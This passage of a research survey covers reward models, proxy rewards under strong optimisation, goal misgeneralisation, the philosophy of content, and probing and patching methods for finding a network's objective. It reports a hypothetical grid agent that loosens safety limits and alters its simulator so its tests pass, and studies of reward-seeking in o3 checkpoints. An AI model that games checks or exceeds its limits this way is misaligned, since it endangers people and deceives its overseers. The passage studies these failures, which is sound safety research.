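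Shang and colleagues used a larger sample, training four language models with 13 reward models each. They also tried a modified accuracy measure that ignores a wrong ranking if the rejected answers all score below the language model's current average, because training would make those answers less likely anyway. The modified measure usually predicted the results better than ordinary accuracy, but its correlation with the gain in true reward stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings.

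Accuracy is much more useful when the reward model only has to choose between finished answers. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built *RewardBench 2*, a test of 1,865 prompts covering subjects such as factual accuracy, mathematics and safety. For most prompts, the reward model has to pick the one good answer out of four. They then had a language model write 16 answers to each question in several other tests, and used 113 reward models to select the answer each scored highest. The reward models' scores on *RewardBench 2* had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the answers they selected. This makes sense, because choosing the best of several answers depends only on how the reward model ranks them. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for this use.

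Malik and colleagues also used 17 reward models to train language models with reinforcement learning. Very low benchmark scores somewhat predicted poor results, but reward models that scored anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good language models. Some high-scoring reward models produced much worse ones, usually because the reward model was built from a different starting model than the language model being trained. Malik and colleagues conclude that good training requires an accurate reward model but also depends on other things.

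### Can a worse match be a better reward?

These results support the distinction between representational success and task success, some better than others. Ranking accuracy is a weak test of representational success. The reward (10, 0.01, 0) puts the outcomes in the right order, but it implies that a 1% chance of A is better than a certainty of B, and the family would strongly disagree. Its correlation distance from the family's values is 0.31. So when a reward that ranks outcomes accurately trains a policy badly, it may also be a poor match for the intended objective.

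The stronger evidence comes from cases where an inaccurate reward worked better than the true one. In the experiment by Razin and colleagues, the true reward matched the objective perfectly by definition, yet training with it made slower progress at first. In the chatbot example, giving the passable answer a reward of 0 makes the reward function less accurate, but can produce a better chatbot after enough training.

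One could reply that the 0 isn't an error. As a description, it wrongly implies that the passable answer is no better than a useless one. But as an instruction to the training algorithm, it means something like "give this answer less often", which may be the right instruction. If the purpose of a reward is to train the chatbot, perhaps we should judge its content by how well it does that.

This reply is partly right, since a reward can have both kinds of content and only one of them may be wrong. But we can call the advice good only because the true values of the excellent and passable answers are 1 and 0.5. The reward misstates one of those values. If the designers later used the same reward to choose between a finished passable answer and a useless one, it wouldn't distinguish them. Whether the error helps depends on the starting policy, the algorithm and the length of training, but it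 is an error in every case.

### Proxies under strong optimisation

Useful errors may become dangerous when a system optimises its reward very well. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue that a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed proxy reward based on outcomes will tend to cause a catastrophe.

They call a result catastrophic if it falls below a threshold somewhere between what two robots would achieve on average. The first is a humanoid robot controlled by a random neural network, which will probably fall over and lie there, useless but harmless. The second is a superintelligent robot that maximises a random reward function, and it may rearrange the whole world to maximise that reward.

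The main theorem states how much information about the true reward a proxy must contain to avoid this:

bits needed ≥ (1/p) × [v log₂(v/b) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v)/(1 − b))]

Here v is the catastrophe threshold, and b is the average true value that results from optimising the best reward chosen in ignorance, plus half its standard deviation. For any particular outcome, there is some chance that a capable agent could bring it about if it tried, averaged over the environments the agent might face, and p is that chance for the most attainable outcome.

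Suppose v is 0.5, b is 0.001 and p is one in a billion. The expression in brackets is about 4, so the proxy needs at least 4 billion bits. A comparison between two clips provides at most one bit, so the designers would need at least 4 billion comparisons. Marklund and colleagues think real cases could require far more. For an agent that maintains software, describing one safe outcome might take terabytes, and the designers might have to describe millions or billions of such outcomes because most would turn out to be unattainable.

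The theorem depends on several conditions:

- The reward depends only on outcomes, and the designers fix the proxy before the agent learns about its environment.
- The agent then finds the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.
- The values of different outcomes are independent, so learning how good one is reveals nothing about any other.
- How good the outcomes are is also independent of which ones the agent can bring about.

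The third condition is the hardest to accept. Someone who likes a clean house with the chairs on the left will probably also like it with the chairs on the right, and reward models depend on such similarities. Marklund and colleagues therefore prove a second version in which outcomes fall into known groups and every outcome in a group has the same value. This could greatly reduce the number of bits, since reaching any outcome in a group is usually easier than reaching a particular one. They reply that similar outcomes may be either all attainable or all unattainable, in which case grouping doesn't help. That seems doubtful for the house, because a robot that can't reproduce one exact arrangement of every object and speck of dust can usually produce another that is just as clean.

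Even if the numbers are uncertain, the mechanism is plausible. In one of their examples, an agent runs the software for an electricity grid and is rewarded for having few outages and passing tests in a simulator. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them. It also alters the simulator so that its software still passes. Both changes raise the reward while making a catastrophic blackout more likely. An agent acting at random would be very unlikely to make either change.

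This is compatible with STARC's guarantee, which limits the harm a sufficiently close reward can cause, however capable the agent is. If Marklund and colleagues are right, getting that close may take too much information, particularly when the designers don't know which environment the agent will face.

Marklund and colleagues prove that even a proxy containing very little information about the true reward can lead to better results than having no information, if the agent optimises it only weakly. In the proof, the agent is penalised for moving away from a harmless starting policy, much as language models are in training. The theorem shows that a suitable proxy and strength of optimisation exist, but not how to find them.

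Marklund and colleagues leave open what happens when designers stop training early and then freeze the system. Such a system may not be maximising the proxy at all. But if it has learned its own objective and plans well enough to pursue it, that objective replaces the proxy, and the designers may know much less about it than about the proxy.

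## When several objectives fit the same training

A frog has an internal state that makes it shoot out its tongue when something small and dark moves across its view. In a pond, the frog usually catches a fly this way, but it will also snap at a pellet from an air gun. Philosophers have argued for decades about what the state represents. The same difficulty arises for a learned objective whenever several goals would have earned the same reward in training.

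### What the frog is after

The frog's case contains three problems that are easy to run together.

One difference between the candidate contents is how far along the causal chain they lie. Light from the fly makes a pattern on the frog's retina, the pattern sets off the internal state, the tongue shoots out and the frog gets a meal. *Should the teleosemanticist be afraid of semantic indeterminacy?* (Bergman, 2021) follows the philosopher Karen Neander in arranging the candidates in a series. The frog tracks small dark moving things in order to track flies, and tracks flies in order to get food. Neander calls the candidates at the start of the series "low" contents and those at the end "high".

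Another question is how specific the content is. Papineau's appeal to specific functions gives the frog's representation the content "flying insect". Bergman asks why the function isn't to catch non-poisonous flying insects, since no other part of the frog keeps poisonous ones out of its mouth. Neander raises the same objection using male hoverflies, which chase females. If content includes everything that past success required, a male that chases an infertile female has misrepresented her.

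The last question is whether the content is a disjunction, such as "fly or pellet". If it is, the frog makes no mistake when it snaps at a pellet, and adding other targets to the disjunction would rule out any other mistake in the same way.

| Problem | Candidates for the frog | Candidates for a cleaning robot |
|---|---|---|
| How far along the causal chain? | Pattern of light, dark moving thing, fly, food | No rubbish in the image, no rubbish on the floor, a pleased family, reward |
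| How specific? | Insect, flying insect, non-poisonous flying insect | Rubbish, dry rubbish, dry rubbish in this house |
| A disjunction? | Fly or pellet | Rubbish or phones |

Theories that appeal to selection can rule out a plain disjunction such as "fly or pellet". No pellet ever fed a frog's ancestor, so selection never favoured snapping at pellets as such. Likewise, if the robot trained in a house with only rubbish on the floor, it was never rewarded for a phone. But the disjunction tends to come back as a single, broader description that fits the history. "Small dark moving thing" covers pellets without mentioning them, and "whatever is on the floor" covers phones.

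For some AI systems, the causal chain also extends into the training process. A language model that thinks about reward could be thinking about what the grader wants, about what will change its own parameters, or about a number in a particular place in memory. *Physics of RL*, an online essay about how training might produce reward-seeking, lists these possibilities and leaves open which one a model would have in mind. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* similarly treats reward-seeking as one of a family of motivations that training would favour about equally.

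### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known case of this in a trained system comes from CoinRun, a platform game in which a program generates a new level each time. The agent starts at the left and has to get past pits and enemies. It earns a reward for touching a coin, which also ends the level. In the standard game, the coin is always at the far right.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco and colleagues trained agents on this game and then put the coin in random places. The agents still jumped over the pits and avoided the enemies, but they commonly ran past the coin to the end of the level, where there was nothing to collect. "Goal misgeneralisation" means that an agent keeps its skill in new levels but uses it to go to the wrong place, as these agents did.

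The case fits Neander's series closely. During training, the agents ran right in order to reach the end of the level, and reaching the end got them the coin. On the low reading, their goal was the end of the level and they achieved it, while on the high reading they were after the coin and looked for it in the wrong place. The high reading seems strained when the coin is in plain view, though an agent that could find the coin in training without recognising it may never have learned to recognise it.

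Langosco and colleagues also found that moving the coin in 2% of the training levels was enough to prevent the failure. They didn't try smaller percentages.

### How rare a distinguishing level can be

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, took up the question of smaller percentages. They compare a true goal with a proxy goal, level by level:

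- A level is **non-distinguishing** if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal.
- A level is **C-distinguishing** if some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal falls short of the best possible true return by more than C.

The definitions deliberately treat the two goals differently. A level counts only if training on it can penalise an agent for pursuing the proxy, so it doesn't count just because the true goal's best policy does badly by the proxy's standard.

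Suppose returns run from 0 to 1 and 1% of the training levels are distinguishing. An agent that pursues the proxy everywhere loses nothing in the other 99% and at most 1 in each distinguishing level, so its average return is within 0.01 of the best. If training stops once the agent is within 0.02 of the best, it can stop with this agent. If every level after training is distinguishing, the same agent may lose almost all of the available return. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove more generally that whenever the share of distinguishing levels is no larger than the shortfall that training tolerates, some policy that pursues the proxy counts as good enough. Their theorem shows that training can end with such a policy, but not how often it will, since that depends on which policies a network tends to learn.

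Their alternative is to train for minimax expected regret. An adversary, in practice another algorithm, chooses levels where the agent's return falls far short of the best possible, and the agent trains on those. If the agent ignores the coin, the adversary can choose only levels where the coin has been moved. An agent whose regret is at most 0.02 on every level has an expected regret of at most 0.02 on any mixture of levels, including mixtures not seen in training. This assumes that the agent can see which level it is in, and the guarantee is a little weaker when it has only partial information.

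The experiments used three simulated mazes with a mouse. In the first, the cheese was usually in the top left corner, so "go to the corner" was the proxy. In the second, the cheese was usually on a dish. In the third, the mouse collected keys to open chests. Training levels mostly had 3 keys and 10 chests, so collecting every key was useful. The test levels had 10 keys and 3 chests, so a mouse that still collected every key wasted time.

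With ordinary training on a fixed mixture of levels, the mouse learned the proxy in the corner maze and the key maze unless at least about 10% of the levels distinguished it from the intended goal. In the dish maze, 1% was enough to prevent this. These results suggest that the 2% figure for CoinRun is specific to that game.

The regret-based methods did better in most cases. In the corner maze, all of them worked when 1% of levels were distinguishing levels, and some worked with fewer. The most advanced method kept a store of high-regret levels, made small random changes to them, and calculated the best possible return on each level exactly. It generalised well in all three mazes at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels the researchers tried, down to 1 in 100,000.

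For most real tasks, though, nobody knows the best possible return, so the adversary has to estimate it, for instance from the agent's best result so far on the level. In the key maze, the mouse rarely did well by luck on levels that distinguish the objectives, so the estimates for those levels were too low. The method that edits levels then did worse than ordinary training.

Two assumptions limit the method. First, the adversary must be able to reach distinguishing levels. When the training mixture contained none, the method worked only if its edits could create them. Second, the reward must be correct in those levels, and a designer who never imagined the coin anywhere else may not have considered what the reward should be there. But the designer doesn't need to guess the proxy in advance, which is a considerable advantage over adding levels by hand.

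### No fact of the matter

Better training changes which goal a system ends up with, but it doesn't establish what the goal was while several candidates still fitted the training. Bergman argues that for simple systems like the frog, nothing determines which candidate is the goal, and that a theory isn't defective for implying this.

Bergman argues that the frog's indeterminacy is much like vagueness. Most people accept that "tidy" has borderline cases without concluding that the word is meaningless. On every reading, the frog is right when there is a fly in front of it and wrong when there is nothing there. Only the pellet is a borderline case, because the frog is right about it on the low reading and wrong on the high one.

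Suppose 80 of the 100 things a frog snaps at are flies. If its state means "small dark moving thing", the state is correct all 100 times, but only 80% of the correct states bring a meal. If it means "food", the state is correct 80 times, and every correct state brings a meal. The philosopher Manolo Martínez describes this as a choice between making the state true more often and making its truth more valuable. Nothing about the frog seems to favour either meaning.

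Bergman also argues that the view is true, not just harmless. Neander and Millikan have different theories, and they also disagree about which content a successful theory should give the frog. Bergman thinks the best explanation is that the frog has no single content. This seems the weaker part of the case. People can disagree for a long time about questions that have answers, and Neander and Millikan are not the most neutral judges of what is intuitive, because each has a theory to defend.

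In reply to the worry that human beliefs and desires would be indeterminate too, Bergman argues that they have determinate contents because people reason with them. The frog's state only fires the tongue, but a person can think that something is a fly and that it isn't food, and act on one thought without the other.

If that is right, how definite a learned objective is depends on how much else the system does with it. The CoinRun agent seems similar to the frog, because in training it had no occasion to treat the coin and the end of the level as separate things. A language model that can plan a route to a coin and explain why a coin might lie somewhere other than the end can tell the two apart, so its goal could be definite even if its training rewarded both equally.

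### Function, mechanism and interpretation

Other philosophers look for further facts to settle the matter. Some appeal to facts about function, but they draw different conclusions from them. Millikan starts from the part of the system that uses the state, which needs food and not just something dark, and so arrives at high contents. Neander starts from what the state responds to. She argues that a frog that snaps at a pellet is working as it should, so it is odd to call this an error. But the pattern of light on the retina sets off the state even more directly than the pellet does, and hardly anyone thinks the frog represents its own retina. Shea's evidential test implies that the CoinRun agent represents the coin, because the agent would get more reward if it tracked the coin perfectly. In the original levels, though, the coin was at the end of the level, so the test can't distinguish between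 the two until someone moves the coin.

Examining the agent's network can rule out more objectives. If nothing in the network responds to the coin, then it has nothing that could represent a goal about coins, whatever goal training was meant to select. Examining the network is also the only way to tell whether a system has a goal in Hubinger and colleagues' sense. But finding a component that responds to the end of the level doesn't show whether the agent wants to reach the end for its own sake or as a sign of something else.

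Interpretationists hold that a system has a certain goal if that goal belongs to the best overall interpretation of its behaviour. On Donald Davidson's version of the view, as Cappelen and Dever (2024) describe it in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, content is whatever makes the best rational sense of how a creature gets from what it perceives to what it does. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* similarly treats talk of motivations as a model that helps to predict what an AI system will do, without claiming that anything inside the system is shaped like a motivation.

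An experiment with maze agents illustrates that this needn't be empty, as it would be if some goal could always explain any behaviour. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to reach an object of a certain colour and shape, then gave them mazes with two objects and recorded which they reached first. The 24 objects made 276 pairs. An agent could have behaved erratically, since its training didn't specify how to choose between two objects. Instead, one score per object, fitted on three quarters of the pairs, correctly predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of the rest. Twenty-four scores couldn't do that unless the choices had a pattern, and an interpretationist can reasonably say that the agent's preferences consist in that pattern.

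The method has trouble when different combinations of belief and goal explain the same behaviour. The CoinRun agent could want the coin but believe that coins are always at the end and that the shiny thing it just passed is scenery. An interpretationist can dismiss this as needlessly complicated. The robot with the phone is a harder case, because wanting to clear the floor and mistaking phones for rubbish are both ordinary explanations. Observing more behaviour may help. If the robot leaves a phone alone once its owner has picked it up and used it, it probably hadn't recognised the phone before. If two interpretations would still fit equally well after every such test, the interpretationist concludes that there is nothing further to know, which is close to Bergman's position but reached by different reasoning.

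### Goals with no human name

People already have words for all these candidates, such as coins, rubbish and food. Cappelen and Dever argue that an AI system's contents could be alien, meaning that no human concept matches them.

In one of their examples, average lifespans are falling in a community, and an AI system searches medical records, weather, crime reports and traffic data for the cause. It finds a factor shared by some hospital patients, a flock of migrating birds and a recent spell of high pressure. The factor might be a disease nobody has named, or it might cut across categories such as disease and violence and be impossible to describe in English.

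A cleaning robot might remove nearly everything a family calls rubbish, along with phones that lie face down and jigsaw pieces in poor light, but leave certain bottles where they are. Describing this as "removing rubbish, with mistakes" assumes that the robot has the human goal but pursues it badly. The robot may instead have its own category of things to remove and apply it without error.

Davidson might reply that we can always translate, given enough patience. Cappelen and Dever think translation can fail even for a system that clearly sorts things intelligently, because we may have no category that sorts them the same way. Translation may also fail because the method looks for beliefs, desires or rational action, and a system might have none of these. This last possibility is easier to accept for GPT-3, which they use as an example, than for an agent rewarded in training for reaching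 goals.

They suggest two ways of coping: we could find a human content that is similar to the alien one or overlaps with it, or we could adopt the alien content as our own. To adopt it, we could introduce the word "gloobish" for whatever the system picks out, but if the word means only "what makes the red light flash", we have learned very little. We would want "gloobish" to mean the property itself, and that requires some idea of what gives the system's states their content.

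Unlike a translator, an engineer can compare a learned reward with the intended one without putting either into words. A distance such as STARC uses only the numbers that each reward assigns, so it would work just as well for gloobish. This method may not work for the goal inside a trained network, because there may be no list of numbers to compare.

There has to be some limit on what counts as alien content, or anything could have it. Cappelen and Dever imagine someone who insists that a pet rock is saying that it's snowing, because for rocks the arrangement of quartz crystals determines meaning. They answer that a theory of what gives something content has to fit what content is for, such as letting us assess actions as reasonable or not. An economic planning system could meet this requirement in a very unfamiliar way, but the rock can't. The requirement still allows many kinds of content,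 and the robot's odd category would qualify because it guides what the robot does and explains where the robot succeeds.

### Plus and quus

Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) raises a problem that more evidence would not solve. Suppose someone who has never added a number as large as 57 is asked for 68 plus 57 and says 125. Kripke defines "quus" as a function that gives the same result as addition when both numbers are below 57, and gives 5 otherwise. Every sum the person had done before fits quus as well as plus. Kripke asks what makes it true that they meant plus all along, so that 125 is the right answer by their own rule and 5 is a mistake.

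When we merely lack evidence, there is a fact we haven't found. Kripke's sceptic allows us to know everything about the person's past, including everything that went through their mind, and still finds nothing that determines that they meant plus. If they once told themselves to count two heaps together, "count" could have had a quus-like meaning too. It doesn't help that plus is simpler, because simplicity is a reason to prefer one hypothesis about a fact over another, and the sceptic doubts that there is such a fact.

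Kripke rejects the reply that the person meant plus because they were disposed to say 125. He objects that people's dispositions are finite, while addition covers infinitely many cases, and that people are also disposed to make mistakes. If meaning were just whatever someone is disposed to say, those mistakes would be correct.

Neural networks make the contrast unusually clear because the evidence can, in principle, be complete. A frozen network with a camera can receive only finitely many different images, and engineers could run it on any of them. Suppose they establish that the robot would throw away a phone in every house they can simulate. They now know everything it is disposed to do with phones, but they still can't say whether throwing one away is a mistake about what counts as rubbish or a success at clearing the floor. Running the network again won't help, because they lack a standard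 for calling some of its responses errors.

Theories of function take a standard from the system's history. But that history is finite, and "remove rubbish" and "clear the floor" fit it equally well, just as plus and quus both fit the person's sums. Some philosophers follow David Lewis in holding that some properties are more natural than others, and that the content of a representation is the most natural candidate that fits. This view selects plus over quus. Its result for the robot is less welcome. Being on the floor is arguably a more natural property than being rubbish, which depends on what somebody wants to keep, so the robot's objective would be "clear the floor".

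The problem applies to designers as well. When the family asked for the rubbish to go, they had never thought about a half-finished jigsaw, and they may have had nothing in mind that settled whether it counted as rubbish. Kripke, interpreting Wittgenstein, suggests that we count someone as following a rule when their answers agree with those of a community. This idea is practical for intended objectives. The family and their neighbours would agree at once about the phone, and where they wouldn't agree, the objective itself may be unsettled.

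### Why training favours some of them

Even when past rewards don't single out one objective, training is more likely to produce some objectives than others. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* gives two reasons. A pattern of thinking spreads to the extent that it leads to behaviour that training reinforces, and some patterns are more likely than others from the start. When two objectives produce the same behaviour throughout training, reinforcement favours neither, so which one results depends on their starting likelihoods. This is presumably why *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* describes a model's motivations as more underspecified than its actions.

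Brown and Young's maze experiments show some of these leanings. Their agents received the maze as an image and processed it with a kind of network commonly used for images. An agent that had learned to reach a red cross could have been seeking red things or crosses, much like Hubinger and colleagues' imagined agent with the red doors. On the whole, shape influenced the agents more than colour did. Crosses had the most influence of any shape, and black had the least of any feature.

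The agents' preferences also depended on their earlier training. Each of 96 agents trained on one object and then on another, and values from the first stage often survived the second, even for features that were no longer rewarded. If the two objects shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the agent's preference for it, and the agent learned less about the new feature. An agent that trains on a red diamond and then a red cross can therefore care a lot about red and little about crosses. Reversing the order can produce different preferences. So the last stage of training alone doesn't determine the goal, even when the agent performs well on that stage. These are small agents in small mazes, but companies also train language models in several stages with different rewards.

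Simplicity also influences which objective a policy learns. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) predicts that training moves from simple policies with high regret to complex policies with low regret, and reports sudden shifts of this kind in a grid world. This would explain the CoinRun result, because running right is simpler than finding a coin and leaves no regret for training to reduce when the coin is always at the end.

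Training may also favour a strategy because it works in many environments. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework that quantifies the pressures that make a model's trait more common during reinforcement learning. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours such general strategies, including reward seeking.

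Training in many environments can favor a general strategy over tricks that each work in only one. As a rough calculation, suppose there is enough compute for 5,000 attempts. In a single environment, a local trick and a general strategy both get 5,000 attempts' worth of practice. If the attempts are spread evenly over 50 environments, each local trick gets only 100. The general strategy also gets 100 in each environment, plus some benefit from the other 4,900. If a tenth of that practice carries over, the general strategy has the equivalent of 590 attempts in each environment.

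*Physics of RL* works through an earlier toy model of the same question. Each attempt at a task either involves reasoning about reward or doesn't, and both approaches improve with practice. In a single environment, reward-seeking comes to dominate if it starts out more effective or improves fast enough to catch up. With more environments, it can dominate from a much lower starting probability, as long as it is more effective on average and transfers between environments at least as well as the skills specific to each one. The toy model leaves out a lot, including the possibility that practice at the task itself also helps the reward-seeking approach. One reader objected that reasoning about reward takes extra work, which is unnecessary if the model needs the local skill anyway. Another pointed out that arithmetic also generalises across environments. Training on more environments therefore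 favours general strategies, of which reward-seeking is only one.

Reward-seeking complicates the advice from the mazes. Varied levels stopped the mouse from learning to go to the corner because the corner earned nothing in some of them. No level can rule out reward-seeking this way, because a level that separated the cheese from the reward would have to reward something else, and a reward-seeking mouse would do well there too. Varying the levels removes narrower proxies but may strengthen reward-seeking.

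Whether models learn to seek reward in practice is unsettled. Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that versions of OpenAI's o3 from later in one training run sided more with what they believed their grader wanted. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to replicate this on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after such training, and didn't find the effect. A model that does seek reward might also behave well outside training. *Physics of RL* suggests that it could start working out what a good reward model would reward if there were one, and its behaviour would then depend on its idea of a good reward model.

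## Testing what a trained network's objective is about

Past rewards are often consistent with several objectives, so researchers need other evidence to tell which one a network has. They can look inside the network for information about each candidate objective. They can also change the network's internal states or its beliefs and see how its behaviour responds.

### Finding information and finding its use

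A network processes its input in layers, each of which produces a list of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property from these activations. For a cleaning robot, they could record activations at thousands of moments, label each moment by whether a phone was on the floor, and train a probe to predict the label. If the probe does well on new examples, the activations contain information about phones.

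The robot may still not use that information. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the workings of neural networks, notes that activations can contain "leftover" information from earlier processing that later layers never access. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, considers it a main limitation of probing that a probe can find information the network doesn't use. Researchers responded by altering activations and watching for effects. If they erase the information about phones and the robot behaves exactly as before, the robot probably wasn't using that information.

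This matters especially for goals, because a probe does not measure what a state brings about. On Shea's definitions, a state has directive content only if what it brings about helps explain the system's success.

Probes and activation patching can give conflicting evidence about the same activations. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) trained an image network to count black shapes, which it learned to do perfectly. They then used activation patching, copying some activations from the network's run on one image into its run on another. The first image contained shapes A and B, and the second contained only A. Copying the middle-layer activations for shape A changed the network's answer for the second image from 1 to 2, even though A was in both images. Probes had recovered little about the total from those activations. In the final layers, probes could read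 the total from the shapes' activations more than 90% of the time, but copying those activations did not change the answer.

Someone using only the probes would have looked for the count in the wrong layers. But Huang and Chang point out that patching alone can also mislead, because it shows that some activations matter without showing what information they carry.

Even when a network uses the information a probe detects, the probe can rely largely on features other than those the network uses most. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a probe for truth in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a language model from Google, while the model was instructed to give false answers. They broke the activations down into 16,384 features, only a few of which are active at once. Of the 100 features with the most weight in the probe, only 12 were among the 100 that most affected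 the model's answer. Removing 16 features that ranked high on both measures changed the answer on 13% of statements. Removing 16 that ranked high only for the probe changed it on 6%, and removing 16 random ones changed it on 1%.

When removing the shared features changed the model's answer, the change was nearly always from "true" to "false", regardless of which was correct. The features influence the answer, but removing them didn't make the model honest.

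Interventions can also go wrong. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) judges them by their completeness and selectivity. If an intervention is incomplete and erases only some of the robot's information about phones, the robot may keep using the rest. If it is unselective and also damages the robot's ability to see small objects, the robot's behaviour may change even if it never used the information about phones.

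### The maze network

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) used interventions to look for a goal in a network from the group that trained the CoinRun agent. The network controls a mouse in a maze. During training, the cheese was always in a small region at the top right. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to it and sometimes to the top right corner.

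In about 5,000 mazes where the mouse had to choose between the cheese and the corner, a formula based on three distances correctly predicted in 82.4% of cases whether it would reach the cheese. Always guessing that it would was right 71.4% of the time. The straight-line distance to the cheese made a difference even after allowing for the number of steps to reach it, so seeing cheese nearby seems to draw the mouse towards it. Neither "it wants cheese" nor "it wants the corner" describes this behaviour well.

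About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 grids called channels, each a rough 16-by-16 map of the maze. Mini and colleagues looked at these channels and found eleven with high activations wherever the cheese was. They tested the eleven by replacing their activations with those from another maze. This changed the mouse's most likely move at the point of choice in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect behaviour mostly, though not entirely, by encoding the position of the cheese.

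The researchers then removed the cheese and tried to send the mouse to a square of their choice by raising a single activation, out of 32,768, at the point in one channel that corresponds to that square. They measured success by the geometric mean of the network's probabilities for each step of the direct route to the square. This path probability averaged 0.647 over all the squares they targeted. Raising one activation in each of the eleven channels increased it to 0.695, and putting real cheese on the square worked better than either.

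These figures are per step, so small differences compound over a route. On a ten-step route, 0.647 per step gives the mouse about a 1.3% chance of going straight to the target, and 0.695 gives about 2.6%.

The information the network uses to find cheese is spread across channels and partly duplicated, since editing eleven channels worked better than editing one. Real cheese worked better than editing all eleven, so parts of the network the researchers hadn't found probably track cheese too. The edits also worked best for squares near the route to the top right corner. The network evidently still tended to head for that corner after the edits, and the experiment didn't locate the source of this tendency.

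Mini and colleagues call the channels goal representations, but the evidence fits the more modest claim that they represent where the cheese is. Someone who hears that a café has moved will walk to a different street for lunch, because their belief about its location has changed but they still want lunch. Raising an activation may likewise change the network's representation of where the cheese is while leaving its objective the same. The edited mouse also tended to ignore a target far from the corner, just as it ignores real cheese there.

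The channels could still have both descriptive and directive content, like Shea's motor command. The evidence for a separate goal would be better if an edit made the mouse avoid cheese, or look for something else, while the network still correctly represented where the cheese was.

### Goal-directedness in a language model

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, February 2026) applied both kinds of test to GPT-OSS-20B, an open language model from OpenAI. The model received a maze as a grid of text symbols, with instructions to reach a goal square in as few steps as possible, and chose one move at a time.

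The model's behaviour mostly fitted that goal. It chose fewer optimal moves as the mazes became larger and had more walls, as expected of an agent with limited ability. Rotating or reflecting a maze, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time.

The model also went for keys when they were useless. With the door removed, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs. It made few bad moves in these mazes, but 75% of them were towards the key. When two routes were equally short and one had a key on it, the model picked up the key 67% of the time. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. If so, these results bear more directly on a learned objective than the rest of the study does, since the goal of reaching the square came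 from the instructions.

The researchers then trained probes to reconstruct the maze from the model's activations. The best probe identified about 70% of squares correctly. On average, it placed the model and the goal within two steps of their true positions, but it was poor at finding walls. After the model had reasoned about its move, the maze was harder to reconstruct, but a probe could predict the next move 66% of the time, up from 42% before the reasoning.

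With a decoded map, researchers can check whether a wrong move made sense in the maze as the model seemed to represent it. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right on the decoded map. This suggests that many of the failures came from an inaccurate representation of the maze, and that the model was still selecting moves that led toward the goal on its own map.

But the decoded map is an imperfect guide to what the model believes. Averaged over maze sizes, 87% of its moves were optimal in the real maze and 83% on the decoded map. Most of the moves that looked wrong on the decoded map were right in the real maze, so the model must have been using information that the probe missed. Allowing several possible positions for the model and the goal made the decoded maps fit its moves better, though a looser standard is also easier to meet.

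The clearest disagreement came from patching, in which the researchers copied activations from a run where the goal or the model's position was different and so was the best move. Patching a single layer never changed the model's move in 456 attempts, whereas patching all layers at once always did. Yet probes could read the maze from single layers. The information therefore seems to be spread across layers, and nobody has shown that the model acts on the particular activations the probes used.

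As with the mouse, the probes found where the goal square was, but not a state that made reaching it the model's objective.

### Teaching two copies opposite beliefs

Researchers often can't separate a goal from a belief by looking at behaviour alone, as with the robot that throws away a phone. The goal is easier to work out if they can set the belief themselves.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) test whether a language model is trying to please its grader, the automated process that scores its answers. They accept Turner's point that an agent can earn high reward without representing reward, so they don't count high scores as evidence. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards.

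The method starts with two copies of the same model and a harmless choice of programming style, such as two ways of building a list in Python:

1. The researchers generate thousands of documents, such as news articles and company memos, about a world in which the grader prefers the first style and users prefer the second. They train one copy on these documents.
2. They train the other copy on documents in which the preferences are swapped.
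3. They give both copies the same programming tasks and count how often each uses the first style.

If the first copy uses that style 80% of the time and the second copy 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that follows users would have a negative gap, and one that ignores both would have a gap of about zero. The documents never show an AI system following anyone's preference, because the model might simply imitate that behaviour.

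Including a second party solves a problem that Højmark and colleagues found in early trials. They trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then taught it that European law required a certain style. The model inferred that the leadership must agree with the law, and adopted the style. If the documents described only the grader's preference, a model whose objective is to please users could likewise follow that preference, inferring that users share it.

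The researchers checked the method on three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, which they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the gaps always favoured the party that the version was trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to that version's training, since the original model already leaned towards the grader. That is plausible, because the training did move the model towards users. Still, the direction of a single gap isn't always a reliable guide to whom a model was trained to please.

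They then applied the method to four checkpoints (saved versions) from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. The gap in favour of the grader, averaged over 14 sets of programming tasks, grew during training. Gaps between the other parties changed much less, so later versions hadn't simply become more responsive to documents in general.

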